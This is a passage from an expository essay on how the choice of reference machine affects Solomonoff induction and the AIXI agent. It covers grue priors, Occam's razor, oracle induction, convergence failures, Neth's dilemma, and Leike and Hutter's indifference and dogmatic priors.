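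In the other direction, one starts with the weights and builds a machine. Each weight can be written as a sum of powers of one half, and each power of one half becomes a selecting string of the corresponding length. Suppose someone is convinced of grue and wants to give a probability of 3/4 to the sequence of N ones followed by zeros. Since 3/4 = 1/2 + 1/4, this hypothesis gets the strings 0 and 10. Define a machine W that prints the grue sequence if its input begins with 0 or 10, and that runs U on the rest of the input if it begins with 11. W is universal, because the prefix 11 makes it behave like U. For any string x with which the grue sequence begins,

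M_W(x) = 3/4 + 1/4 · M_U(x).

A person who predicts with W becomes far more certain of blue after seeing N green emeralds, because those observations rule out nearly all the alternatives that shared the remaining quarter of the initial probability. If the ordinary green program is 30 bits long on U, the odds in favour of blue are then about three billion to one.

Young extended the theorem by showing that averaging over machines produces no new priors either. So anyone who states a reference machine has also stated a list of weights, and any list of weights gives the prior of some reference machine. Program length doesn't limit how strongly someone can favour one computable hypothesis over another, as long as every hypothesis gets a nonzero weight.

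### The claim to justify Occam's razor

Advocates of Solomonoff induction sometimes argue that it justifies Occam's razor. A Solomonoff predictor favours short programs, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities for every computable source, so favouring simplicity seems to be a reliable way to find the truth.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, restated this argument in terms of priors and concluded that it justifies nothing. In his view, the apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption of effectiveness, which means roughly that the data come from a source that a program can compute or approximate. The prior gives every such source a positive probability, and the theorem then guarantees success if the data come from one of them. But many other assumptions also lead to good predictions if they are true.

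The machine W shows why the convergence can't be attributed to simplicity. W favours grue, which violates Occam's razor if simplicity is measured on U. Yet if emeralds stay green, the predictions made with W also converge to green. Sterkenburg points out that the proof of convergence uses only dominance, which some priors have although no universal machine produces them. The prior of the optimal machine that always prints a first bit was an example. Wood and colleagues show that a universal machine must assign at least c · 2^-K(n) of the remaining probability after n bits to the output stopping there, where c is a constant, because a short program can tell the machine to run any other program for n bits and then stop. They leave open whether the priors of universal machines have any advantage for induction over other dominant priors.

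Even the link between short programs and high probability depends on how we describe the prior. If the input bits come from a biased coin that produces a 1 nine times out of ten, a program of twenty ones has a probability of about 12 per cent, while a program consisting of a single zero has a probability of only 10 per cent, so the longer program is more probable. Sterkenburg proved that suitable universal machines with a biased coin yield exactly the same class of priors as universal machines with a fair one. We can therefore describe any universal prior with a fair coin, which always makes shorter programs more probable, or with a biased coin, which does not always do so.

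*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives a different defence of the razor. It assumes that the history of the world is the output of a program chosen at random, and derives from this that simple laws are more probable. However, "a program chosen at random" has no meaning until we say which machine runs it. If the world runs on V, the same assumption makes grue more probable than green. The essay acknowledges that the theory is sensitive to the machine, and its recommended weights for hypotheses can change by more than a constant factor when the machine changes.

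Defenders of the razor can reply that any fixed machine gives more weight to short descriptions, so people who disagree about lengths still share a preference for short descriptions. They are right up to a point. The weights add up to at most one, so no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or above. There are infinitely many hypotheses but only finitely many programs of any given length, so on every prior the weights must shrink towards zero as the programs get longer, whichever machine we use to measure them, and no prior can favour complicated hypotheses in general.

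This leaves very little of Occam's razor. The part that remains does not tell us which of two given hypotheses to prefer, since both the 30-bit and the 50-bit hypothesis in our example could be among the thousand. It is also true of every prior. If someone gives a string a probability of 1/8, we can give it a three-bit code and call it simple. We can do the same for any set of probabilities, as Ebtekar and colleagues also note, so every predictor favours simplicity in some language. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity is empty unless someone says which languages are legitimate. His doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018), goes further and questions whether compressibility is a good notion of simplicity.

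### Is complexity objective?

Once we choose a machine, the length of its shortest program for x does not depend on anyone's opinion. But if someone has to choose the machine first, complexity may not be a property of the string itself.

Immanuel Kant's theory of knowledge suggests a middle position. Kant held that the mind contributes certain basic laws, such as that every event has a cause, and that we could not experience objects without them. Similarly, one could say that the reasoner contributes the machine's basic operations, and that no string would be simpler than another without them. Complexity would then depend on the reasoner, but it would not be a matter of taste, because anyone who makes inductions needs some such operations.

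The comparison with Kant explains why we cannot infer the choice of machine from experience, but not which machine to use. Kant believed that all human beings share the same basic laws, whereas V lets us compare strings as well as U does. To complete the Kantian answer, we would have to show that people cannot think in terms of V, but Goodman's imaginary speakers who use the word "grue" seem able to think.

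### A plain machine and a separate oracle

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every predictor needs assumptions that do not come from the data, but they divide these assumptions into two parts. Everyone agrees on one plain universal machine U. Each person's knowledge goes on a second input tape, the oracle q, which programs can read but not change. If U is like the command line of a computer, q is like a snapshot of its hard drive and of the World Wide Web. Random input on the plain machine then gives the prior

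M^q(x) = the probability that the output of U with oracle q begins with x.

Prediction with this prior is oracle Solomonoff induction. A short program now means that something is easy to produce from what the reasoner already has. A reasoner with no background needs the full text of *Hamlet* to produce it. A compressed file is enough if the oracle contains a decompression program, a one-line download command is enough with access to the web, and the title is enough for someone who has memorised the play.

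The main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor whose code is p. On every record x, the log loss of M^q exceeds the rival's by at most

log₂ ( M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x) ) + a constant,

where M^{p,q} is the prior of someone who has p in the oracle as well as q. The logarithm measures how many bits p would save in predicting x for a person who already knows q. If p contains next year's share prices and x is the record of those prices, the saving can be enormous. If p is a standard statistical program that anyone can download, the saving is close to zero. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably generate a p with a large saving, even if it uses random bits. A rival can therefore beat oracle Solomonoff induction by a wide margin only if it already contains information about the data that the reasoner lacks.

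This arrangement settles many disputes about languages. A person who prefers Python puts a Python interpreter into the oracle, and a short program can find and run it. The arrangement also accounts for entrenchment, because the web contains "green" in countless tables and programs, and "grue" mainly in discussions of Goodman. A program has to include directions to whatever it uses from the oracle, so its length depends on how easily it can find those things. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. The library is useless, because directions to a book are as long as the book itself, unless the librarians give some books a special place.

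According to the paper, the division between machine and oracle is partly a matter of convention. If q is finite, one can build it into another universal machine that behaves without an oracle exactly as U does with q. Keeping the oracle separate is useful because the constants in the theorems then depend only on the plain machine and are the same for everyone.

The plain machine remains a free choice, and putting knowledge in the oracle does no more to exclude the grue machine than putting it at the start of the record did. If the grue machine V reads the same oracle as U, so that V^q(p) = φ(U^q(p)), the main theorem also holds for V, with slightly different constants. V's user still expects blue after N green emeralds, even when the oracle contains the whole history of the word "green". A record of entrenched words helps only if the machine uses it in the ordinary way.

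Ebtekar and colleagues propose treating U as a Schelling point, a choice people converge on because each expects the others to make it, like a well-known meeting place. They also suggest choosing a machine that is accessible from physics. Such a convention lets people compare their results, but they could converge on V instead.

Using an oracle also means deciding where to put each piece of knowledge. If a record of n green emeralds is part of the data, the probability that the next one is blue approaches zero as n grows. If the record is in the oracle and prediction starts afresh with the next emerald, the probability of blue stays above some positive number, however large n is. A predictor that starts afresh must give weight to every short program from its first prediction onwards, including one that begins with "blue". When the record is part of the data, a program that predicts blue next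 must encode n to switch at the right moment, which makes it longer. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend treating the past as data to minimise the total loss over many episodes. If all past observations were moved into the oracle as background knowledge, they would lose much of their force as evidence.

### How a mind encodes what it sees

Psychologists face another form of the choice of machine when they study what people find simple. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) illustrates how much the length of a definition depends on the basic operations. It uses 65,536 categories, one for each way to sort the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no features into two groups. In a language with nine logical operators, every category has a definition of at most eight symbols. If the only operator is NAND, which means "not both", some categories need 16. If the only operators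 are OR and NOT, some need 35.

The invariance theorem limits the effect of the language to a constant, but Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi observed in 2003, as Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report, that the arbitrary choice then moves to how the mind encodes objects. Kolmogorov complexity applies to strings, so someone has to decide which string represents a face, a melody or the meaning of the word "most". Encoding the meanings of words such as "some" and "most" differently can change which of them is simpler, as one would expect from Müller's result that recoding the data has the same effect on the prior as changing the machine.

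For a psychologist, however, the encoding is a fact about people that experiments might discover. If the machine represents a reasoner's assumptions, one could try to identify it by watching the reasoner learn. Fausto Carcassi and Szymanik tested this on simulated learners whose basic operators they knew, by trying to work out the operators from the learners' behaviour. They succeeded in well under one per cent of the simulated experiments, mainly when there were few operators and the learners strongly preferred simple definitions.

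Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore prefer to measure how quickly neural networks learn a meaning. The order from fastest to slowest is largely the same for LSTMs and transformers, which are quite different kinds of network. The researchers grant that no order can hold for all possible learners, and they limit their hypothesis to the kinds of meaning that human languages express. If they are right, the order would be good evidence about assumptions that people and networks share. It would not show that the assumptions are true, since two learners with the same bias also agree when the bias misleads them.

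### Can any prior be unreasonable?

Even if people may choose any universal machine, some priors can still be criticised, because the requirement that the machine be universal excludes them. One example is the prior of the copying machine, whose user never learns anything from the data.

Strangely, though, the requirement admits W, which favours blue at billions to one after N green emeralds, while it excludes every prior that a computer could actually use, even Laplace's rule of succession. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable method of prediction, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which the method gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. This sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never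 gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so every computable method fails on some computable sequence.

Sterkenburg argues that requiring only that a practical method approximate Solomonoff induction rules out no computable method. For any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation. Neth bases a dilemma on the problem with such approximations.

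Critics can still object if a person's probabilities contradict each other, or if the person switches machines after seeing the data. They can also question whether the machine correctly represents the person's assumptions. Suppose a jeweller claims to predict using V with N equal to one million, but signs contracts to deliver green emeralds from beyond the millionth stone. The contracts show that the jeweller expects those stones to be green, so V misrepresents the jeweller's assumptions. Finally, critics can ask what kinds of data the assumptions would work well for, as Sterkenburg wants machine learning researchers to ask about their own methods.

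A jeweller who sincerely expects blue stones, and signs contracts for them, can answer all these complaints. We can say that hardly anyone shares this expectation and that the prediction of green uses the better entrenched predicate. But if the choice of machine only states assumptions, we cannot say that the jeweller has made a mistake in reasoning.

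## How much a bad machine costs a predictor

A jeweller who sincerely predicts with the grue machine V will find out at emerald N + 1 whether the stones turn blue. If they stay green, and the setting is passive, meaning that predictions don't influence what comes next, the jeweller can notice the error and continue with the same observations as everyone else. The choice of machine should matter least in this setting, and we can calculate how much the mistake increases the jeweller's prediction error.

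### The emerald record on both machines

In the running example, the program for endless ones is 30 bits long on U and 50 on V, and N is about a million. The two users give the same probabilities up to emerald N, so the record up to that point provides no evidence against V. Each incurs about 30 bits of log loss, mostly near the beginning, before the pattern is clear.

After N green stones, the predictor using machine V assigns a probability of about one in a million to the next stone being green. When that stone turns out to be green, this predictor's log loss is about 20 bits, compared with about a millionth of a bit for the predictor using U.

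V's user recovers quickly. Because M_V(x) = M_U(φ(x)), V's user now predicts as a U user would after seeing N green stones and then a blue one, with the colours exchanged after N. That U user would be unsure whether the colour had changed for good or one stone was odd, since both programs have to contain N and their lengths differ by only a few bits. V's user is likewise unsure whether the rule is "green for ever" or "blue after N, apart from one odd green stone". If the two programs are equally long, V's user loses 19 bits at emerald N + 1, because two hypotheses with odds of 2^-20 each predicted green. V's user loses one more bit at emerald N + 2, where green has a probability of one half. The second green stone refutes the odd-stone hypothesis.

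V's user remains somewhat cautious, because the odd stretch could be longer than one stone. A thousand emeralds after N, V's user still gives blue a probability of very roughly one in a thousand, as would someone who started the record at N + 1. U's user gives it about one in a million. But the total extra loss never exceeds 20 bits, since M_V(x) ≥ 2^-20 · M_U(x) for every record x.

To picture these bits as money, suppose both users start with a capital of 1 and bet all of it on every emerald at even odds, dividing it between green and blue in proportion to their probabilities. After n green stones, each has 2^n · M(1^n). Well past N, that is about 2^(n−30) for U's user and 2^(n−50) for V's user. The fortune of V's user stays at about a millionth of the other's, but both fortunes double with nearly every stone, so V's user is only twenty emeralds behind.

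### A loss of 1,000 bits

A grue machine can't lose 1,000 bits on any realistic number of emeralds. The loss at the switch is about K_U(N) bits plus a constant, and even 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, takes fewer than 300 bits to write down. A machine that costs its user 1,000 bits more than U must have some other defect. Here are three examples:

- The stubborn machine runs U if its input begins with 1,000 zeros, and otherwise prints N ones followed by zeros for ever.
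- The switching machine runs U and exchanges the two colours at fifty places. The gaps between these places are up to a million stones long and follow no pattern, so each takes about 20 bits to describe.
- The noise machine, familiar from the discussion of short compilers, runs U only after 1,000 zeros and otherwise copies its input.

If all emeralds are green, the user of each machine loses about 1,030 bits in total, compared with 30 for U's user.

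| Machine | Where the loss occurs | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | about 1,030 bits at emerald N + 1 | about 1 |
| Switching | 30 bits near the start, then about 20 at each switch | roughly 50 |
| Noise | one bit on each of the first 1,030 emeralds | about 260 |

The stubborn machine's user gives green at N + 1 a probability of about 2^-1030, which is far worse than the prediction V's user makes. But the green stone rules out every program except those that run on U, so from N + 2 onwards the stubborn machine's user predicts exactly as U's user does.

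All three sums of squared errors stay below the theorem's limit of about 360. One prediction can add at most 1 to the sum, however confident it was. Someone with a small fixed stake on each emerald would therefore lose the least with the stubborn machine, although all three have the same log loss.

### Any next bit after any data

The limits apply to a machine chosen in advance. If we choose the machine after seeing the data, we can find a universal machine that makes any prediction we like. Let n be the number of observations so far and b the bit we want the machine to predict. The machine that predicted noise in the Boltzmann brain example runs U normally if its first twenty input bits are zeros. Otherwise, it stops U after n bits of output and copies the remaining input. Let T be the same machine, except that it prints b before it starts copying.

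T is universal for the same reason as before, and for any record x of length n it gives the same probability as U. But all inputs that produce x on T continue with b, except for a share of at most 2^-20 that begins with twenty zeros. Hence

M_T(b | x) ≥ 1 − 2^-20 ≈ 0.999999.

With k zeros instead of twenty, the probability is at least 1 − 2^-k, so we can bring it as close to one as we like. T's designer needs to know only the number of observations, not their values. The construction works equally well after twelve observations and after a million, so a longer record does not reduce the range of predictions that some universal machine would make.

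This does not contradict the theorem, which limits only the total number of extra bits. T's user incurs at most 20 over an unlimited future. A long run of good predictions doesn't show that the worst errors are past, since V's user had such a run just before the mistake.

### A dozen observations and a million

How reassuring the limit is depends on the number of observations over which we spread it.

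| Extra loss allowed | Per observation, over 12 | Per observation, over 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.7 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| 1,000 bits | 83 bits | 0.001 bits |

Someone who guesses, giving each colour a probability of one half, loses one bit per emerald, or 12 bits over a dozen. A guarantee that V's user will lose at most 20 bits more than U's user is therefore useless over a dozen emeralds. Even U's user, whose loss is limited to 30 bits, isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. With so few data, the prediction depends mainly on the machine.

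Over a million emeralds, V's user makes at most 50 mistakes, and a user whose machine is 1,000 bits worse than U makes at most 1,030, or about one mistake per thousand emeralds. These bounds keep the average error rate low, but they don't guarantee that any particular prediction, such as the one for emerald N + 1, will be right. Neth cites Adam Elga for the point that long-run convergence does not resolve short-run disagreement, then grants for the sake of argument that long-run agreement is valuable.

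### Random sequences on which predictions never settle

If the source is random, the limits on squared errors apply to averages over the records it might produce. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that a total error far above average is very improbable. Their error at each step is the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible next symbols, where p is the predicted probability and q the true one. For a source with a complexity of 50 bits, the average total is at most about 35. The probability that the total exceeds 35 by c or more is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than one in 20,000 for c = 20.

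The predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability one, but this allows exceptions. Some exceptions look nothing like the source's output, such as endless zeros from a fair coin. Hutter and Muchnik showed that for some universal priors, the exceptions also include sequences that are Martin-Löf random for the source, meaning that they pass every statistical test a program can carry out. Researchers had tried for years to prove that a universal prior converges on all such sequences, and one published proof contained an error.

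Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, gives a short version of their construction. An infinite sequence of coin tosses can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Chaitin's number α is the probability that a universal prefix-free machine halts on random input. Its digits are Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, yet a program can approximate α from below. Q is the fair coin's distribution, restricted to numbers below α.

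Suppose someone uses Q to predict the digits of α one by one. Whenever the next digit is 0, every number that has the same digits so far but continues with 1 is larger than α, and Q gives such numbers no probability. So Q predicts each zero with certainty, while the correct probability is one half. Q is not universal, but mixing it with an ordinary universal prior gives a universal mixture, even when Q has most of the weight. In Hutter and Muchnik's version, which uses a slightly different number, a weight of 8/9 for Q is enough to make the mixture give the next digit a probability of at least 2/3, instead of 1/2, at a share of the positions that does not shrink as the sequence goes on.

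The total extra log loss remains below a constant, as the theorem requires, even though the predictions never converge. On this sequence, the mixture predicts better than a fair coin at some zeros and worse at some ones, and the gains and losses nearly cancel. If the net gain kept growing, α would have a pattern, and a random sequence has none.

These exceptions are consistent with convergence with probability one, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing any of the exceptional sequences, including α. Martin-Löf's definition excludes only those sets of probability zero that a program can specify, and Milovanov explains that the exceptions need not form such a set. α is special because anyone who could solve the halting problem could compute it. In *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) report a result that every universal prior converges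 on a sequence if it passes even the tests that use a solution to the halting problem.

The emerald sequence cannot be an exception, because when a program determines every bit, the source produces one sequence with probability one. If all emeralds are green, both users' predictions are certain to converge to green.

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal prior converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this property might have justified choosing one universal mixture over another, but they proved that no universal mixture has it. Wood and colleagues showed that the prior of every universal machine is such a mixture, so the property cannot single out a privileged machine. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the negative results from the fair coin to other computable sources that satisfy a certain boundedness condition.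 Sterkenburg adds that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which they never come to agree.

Predictors that are not universal can avoid the problem. At each step, Milovanov's method picks the computable source Q that minimizes 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x) for the record x, and predicts with that source alone. It converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but the proven bound on its squared errors grows like K · 2^(1.5K) for a source of complexity K, while the bound for Solomonoff's predictor grows like K. For a source of 100 bits, Milovanov's bound is about 10^47, before any constant factor, and Solomonoff's is about 35. Milovanov does not know whether the actual errors can come close to the larger bound.

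### Neth's dilemma

None of the universal priors discussed so far is computable. Neth argues that this undermines the defence of Solomonoff prediction, because two standard replies to its critics do not work together.

Critics object that predictions depend on the choice of machine. Defenders reply that all universal priors converge with more data. They rely on a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that applies to two priors that give probability zero to the same events. Any two universal priors meet this condition, because each is at least a constant fraction of the other. Two people who use such priors and observe the same data are therefore each certain that their largest disagreement about any event, including events in the distant future, will shrink to zero.

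Critics also object that nobody can compute a universal prior. Defenders reply that we can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Solomonoff described the uncomputable prior as a gold standard for practical methods. However, an algorithm that approaches the correct predictions in the limit need not get closer at every step. Neth mentions this difficulty with the defenders' reply but doesn't rely on it.

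However, the computable approximations need not meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. Neth assumes that a usable approximation is a computable probability distribution, since otherwise an opponent could offer the predictor bets that are certain to lose money. By Putnam's argument, every such distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and this sequence can differ between approximations. Neth's example is the distribution of a fair coin, for which Putnam's construction yields an endless sequence of zeros. The fair-coin distribution gives this sequence probability zero, but another computable distribution can give it probability one.

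When one prior excludes an event that another allows, the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that a person whose prior allows the event must then give positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the two people towards the greatest possible disagreement.

Suppose the users of U and the grue machine V both keep only programs of up to 40 bits and limit the running time. They also reserve one per cent of the prior probability for a fair coin, so that no finite record has probability zero. U's user keeps the 30-bit green program and discards the 50-bit grue program, while V's user keeps the grue program and discards the green one. After emerald N + 1 comes out green, V's user has only the fair coin left. From then on, V's user gives green a probability of one half and loses one bit on every stone. U's user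 is nearly certain of green each time, so the extra loss from using V has no limit.

A cut-off at 60 bits would have protected V's user here. But for any fixed cut-off, there is some N whose description is too long, and the same thing happens on the grue machine with that N.

Neth concludes that defenders have to give up one of their replies. Computable approximations don't guarantee that the difference between a natural machine and a gruesome one will disappear, and no person or computer can use the method that does guarantee it. Agreeing on a natural machine would not be enough either, because people could still approximate its prior in different ways.

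One possible defence is to allow only approximations that exclude the same events. This restores convergence, but all the approximations must then exclude some of the same computable sequences. Neth objects that Solomonoff prediction was meant to detect every computable pattern without such assumptions. A defender could accept this restriction. Sterkenburg shows that the limit on extra log loss holds for any mixture of predictors, so a mixture that gives equal weights to a thousand computable predictors never falls more than about ten bits behind the best of them.

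A defender could also let the predictor consider longer programs, and run them for longer, as data accumulate. V's user would then eventually find the green program and recover. Whichever machine it uses, such a predictor learns any sequence whose program is fast enough to fit within the growing time limit. It still fails on Putnam's sequence, because a program for that sequence must first compute the predictor's own predictions. This reply therefore does not restore universal convergence, but it makes the grue machine much less of a threat than it is under a fixed cut-off.

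Neth also considers whether someone could hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only as tools for calculating it. That would remove the dilemma, but Neth doubts it is possible, because a physical being or machine can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

The dilemma is aimed at people who want a universal prior free of substantive assumptions. It does not trouble those who think the choice of reference machine reflects its user's assumptions, because they never expected everyone to agree eventually. Neth quotes Savage, who was not distressed that honest people might continue to disagree even when they communicate freely.

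## Why a bad machine can mislead an agent for ever

A jeweller who predicts with the grue machine sees the next emerald whatever the prediction was, so the error ends after a stone or two. An agent that chooses actions may never correct its error, because if its reference machine makes an action look bad, the agent avoids that action and never observes the result. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a difference of a few bits between two machines can therefore harm an agent without limit. Their theorems are about AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000.

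### Actions, observations and rewards

In the active setting, an agent and an environment take turns. At step t, the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The observation and reward together form the percept e_t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and network messages, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

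The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. The agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike notes that this description is accurate for a chess program but often not for real-world agents, which are part of the environment they act on.

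Suppose an agent can dig each day in an east mine or a west mine, and its reward is the value of the stones it finds. The daily reward is 0.2 in the east mine and 1 in the west mine, but the agent doesn't know this at the start. Because each reward depends only on the agent's latest choice, computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

An endless series of rewards can add up to infinity, so the agent gives the reward at step t a weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum. This is called discounting. Let Γ_t be the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of a policy π in an environment μ after the history h is then

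V_μ^π(h) = E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …] / Γ_t,

where E is the average over what may happen if the agent follows π. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a mine that pays 0.2 every day has a value of 0.2. A common choice is γ_t = γ^t for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, everything from 459 steps ahead onwards makes up less than one per cent of the value. If the weights are instead zero after some step m, the agent has a lifetime of m and doesn't care what happens later.

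### AIXI

If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate the best policy. AIXI doesn't know the environment and uses a universal prior in its place. The reference machine U now has two inputs, a program p and the actions, and it outputs percepts. Each percept may depend only on the actions up to that step. If coin tosses supply the program, the probability of the percepts e_1…e_t in response to the actions a_1…a_t is

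ξ(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t) = Σ 2^-|p|,

where the sum runs over the programs that make U output these percepts when it reads these actions. This is the universal prior from the passive setting with the actions as an extra input. It is again a universal mixture, now of environments instead of sources. AIXI is a policy with the highest value in ξ.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. For a lifetime of m steps without discounting, AIXI's action at step k is

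a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ 2^-|q|.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of all programs q that would produce a given series of percepts in response to a given series of actions. This sum excludes programs that contradict the history. The bracket contains the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from step m to the present, averaging over the possible percepts and choosing the best action at each step.

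Choosing U for AIXI amounts to choosing a prior, as in the passive setting, so AIXI leaves the choice of prior open, just as Bayesian statistics does. Hutter contrasts the two and calls his theory complete, because fixing "any reasonable U" fully determines AIXI's actions. In 2012 it was still an open question whether the choice of U could do lasting harm.

### The cost of not trying

AIXI does explore when its prior makes that worthwhile. Suppose the agent knows that the east mine pays 0.2 a day. It thinks that the west mine pays 1 every day with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9. On the last day of its life it should dig east, because the west mine pays only 0.1 on average.

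With ten days left, the agent should dig west once. With probability 0.1 it finds the good mine and collects 10 in total. With probability 0.9 it loses a day and returns to the east mine, where it collects 1.8 in the other nine days. On average it collects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62, compared with 2 if it stays in the east. Trying the west once is worthwhile even with only three days left.

Suppose a bad machine lowers the probability that the west mine is good from 0.1 to 2^-20. A predictor who watched someone else dig there would lose about 20 bits on the first day and then know that the mine is good. The agent has to spend a day digging there to find out, and by the same calculation this is worthwhile only if more than about 262,000 days remain, or roughly 700 years. An agent with a shorter life never digs west, although it would earn five times as much there.

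This prior would not stop a sufficiently patient agent, because a trial takes only one day. Leike and Hutter's two constructions have a stronger effect. In one, trials tell the agent nothing useful about its next choice. In the other, the agent expects to lose all its future reward if it makes a single trial.

### The indifference prior

The first construction is for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define a machine U′ that sets aside the first m bits of its program as a string s and uses them to scramble the actions:

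U′(sp, a) = U(p, a ⊕ s).

The symbol ⊕ means that the machine swaps 0 and 1 in the action at step k exactly when the k-th bit of s is 1. Actions after step m stay as they are. U′ is universal because it behaves exactly like U when the program starts with m zeros.

Let ξ′ be the prior of U′. Each string s has the probability 2^-m, so

ξ′(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m) = 2^-m · Σ_s ξ(e_1…e_m | a ⊕ s).

As s runs through all 2^m strings of length m, the scrambled actions a ⊕ s do too, for any actions a. The sum is therefore the same for every a. Under this prior, the agent's actions have no effect on its first m percepts, and later percepts don't affect a policy's value. So every policy has the same value and is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The same proof works with more than two actions if they are numbered from 0 and ⊕ is addition modulo the number of actions.

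In the mines, it is as if someone tossed a coin every morning and swapped the two mines whenever it came up heads. Even an agent that knew that one mine yields 0.2 and the other 1 would expect 0.6 from either choice. Experience doesn't help, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones. After 999 days without a swap, the agent has strong evidence that the first 999 tosses came up tails, but it still has no evidence about the next one.

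The indifference prior works for only m steps, and the number m must be built into the machine. If the agent lives longer, its later actions have their normal effects and the theorem no longer applies. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits, and they compare the problem to the lack of guarantees for a Solomonoff predictor on short sequences. Confusing an agent for a thousand steps with this construction requires a machine that takes a thousand bits to simulate U.

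### The dogmatic prior

The second construction needs far fewer bits, and its effect can last for ever. Choose any computable policy π, however poor, and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and define an environment ν by two rules:

- As long as every action agrees with π, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ.
- From the first action that differs from π, ν pays a reward of 0 at every step for ever.

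The class of environments that ξ covers includes ν, because a program can check whether the actions agree with π. Leike and Hutter then define the dogmatic prior

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

The weights may add up to less than one, as in any universal mixture. Each environment's weight in ξ′ is at least ε/2 times its weight in ξ, so ξ′ is universal too. The agent conforms to π to avoid endless zero reward, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The name "dogmatic" compares the agent to a believer who conforms to a dogma for fear of hell.

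Take ε = 0.1. The punishing world ν has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture ξ has 0.05, or ten parts to one. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 for ν and 0.091 for ξ. Suppose the agent has followed π so far and compares its two options:

- If it continues to follow π, ν and ξ agree about what will happen, so the value is V_ξ^π(h), the same as under the ordinary prior.
- If it deviates, it gets nothing with probability 0.909. With probability 0.091 the world is ordinary, and the value there is at most 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.091.

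Whenever π's expected value under the ordinary prior is more than 0.1, π's action is the only optimal one. For any other ε, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

Let π be the policy of digging in the east mine every day. Once the agent knows that this mine yields 0.2 a day, it keeps following π, because it expects at most 0.091 a day from leaving. It gets 0.8 a day less than it would in the west mine. A longer life doesn't change the comparison, because the possible punishment for leaving would last just as long.

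The agent would leave if the policy became bad enough. Suppose the east mine began to run out, so the agent expected only 0.05 from it, and the value of leaving was 0.7 under the ordinary mixture. Deviating would then be worth 0.7 × 0.091 ≈ 0.064, which is more than 0.05, so the agent would dig west. The dogmatic prior can keep an agent on a mediocre policy indefinitely, but keeping it on one that yields almost no reward requires a smaller ε.

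With a small enough ε, AIXI can imitate any computable policy almost perfectly. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π and any tolerance, there is a universal prior with which AIXI's value at the start differs from π's by less than the tolerance in every environment. Because of discounting, only the first k steps matter much, for example the first 459 if γ = 0.99 and the tolerance is one per cent. There are finitely many histories of up to k steps, and under the ordinary prior π has a positive expected reward after each of them, so one can choose ε below the smallest of these values.

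This ε need not be extremely small. For every program p, another program behaves like p for t steps and then gives reward 1 for ever, and it is only about K_U(t) bits plus a constant longer than p. After t steps, the value of π under the ordinary prior is therefore at least about 2^-K_U(t), up to a constant factor. For t up to 459, the extra length should be no more than a few dozen bits on a compact machine.

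If an agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. The policy need not be computable, because a finite table can list its actions for every history within that lifetime.

Leike later changed the construction so that every environment has its own punishing copy, which behaves the same while the agent follows π and gives no reward after a deviation. The copies together get weight 1 − ε and the original mixture gets ε. With ε = 0.1, the value of deviating is at most 0.1, compared with at most 0.091 in the earlier construction. This version doesn't require the mixture to be one of the environments, so it also works for Bayesian agents that consider fewer hypotheses than AIXI, as long as their hypotheses include the punishing copies.

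### Why following the policy never disproves the threat

ν and ξ give every percept the same probability as long as the agent follows π, so its observations never change the odds between the two. The odds are ten to one in favour of the punishing world on the first day and remain so after a million days in the east mine.

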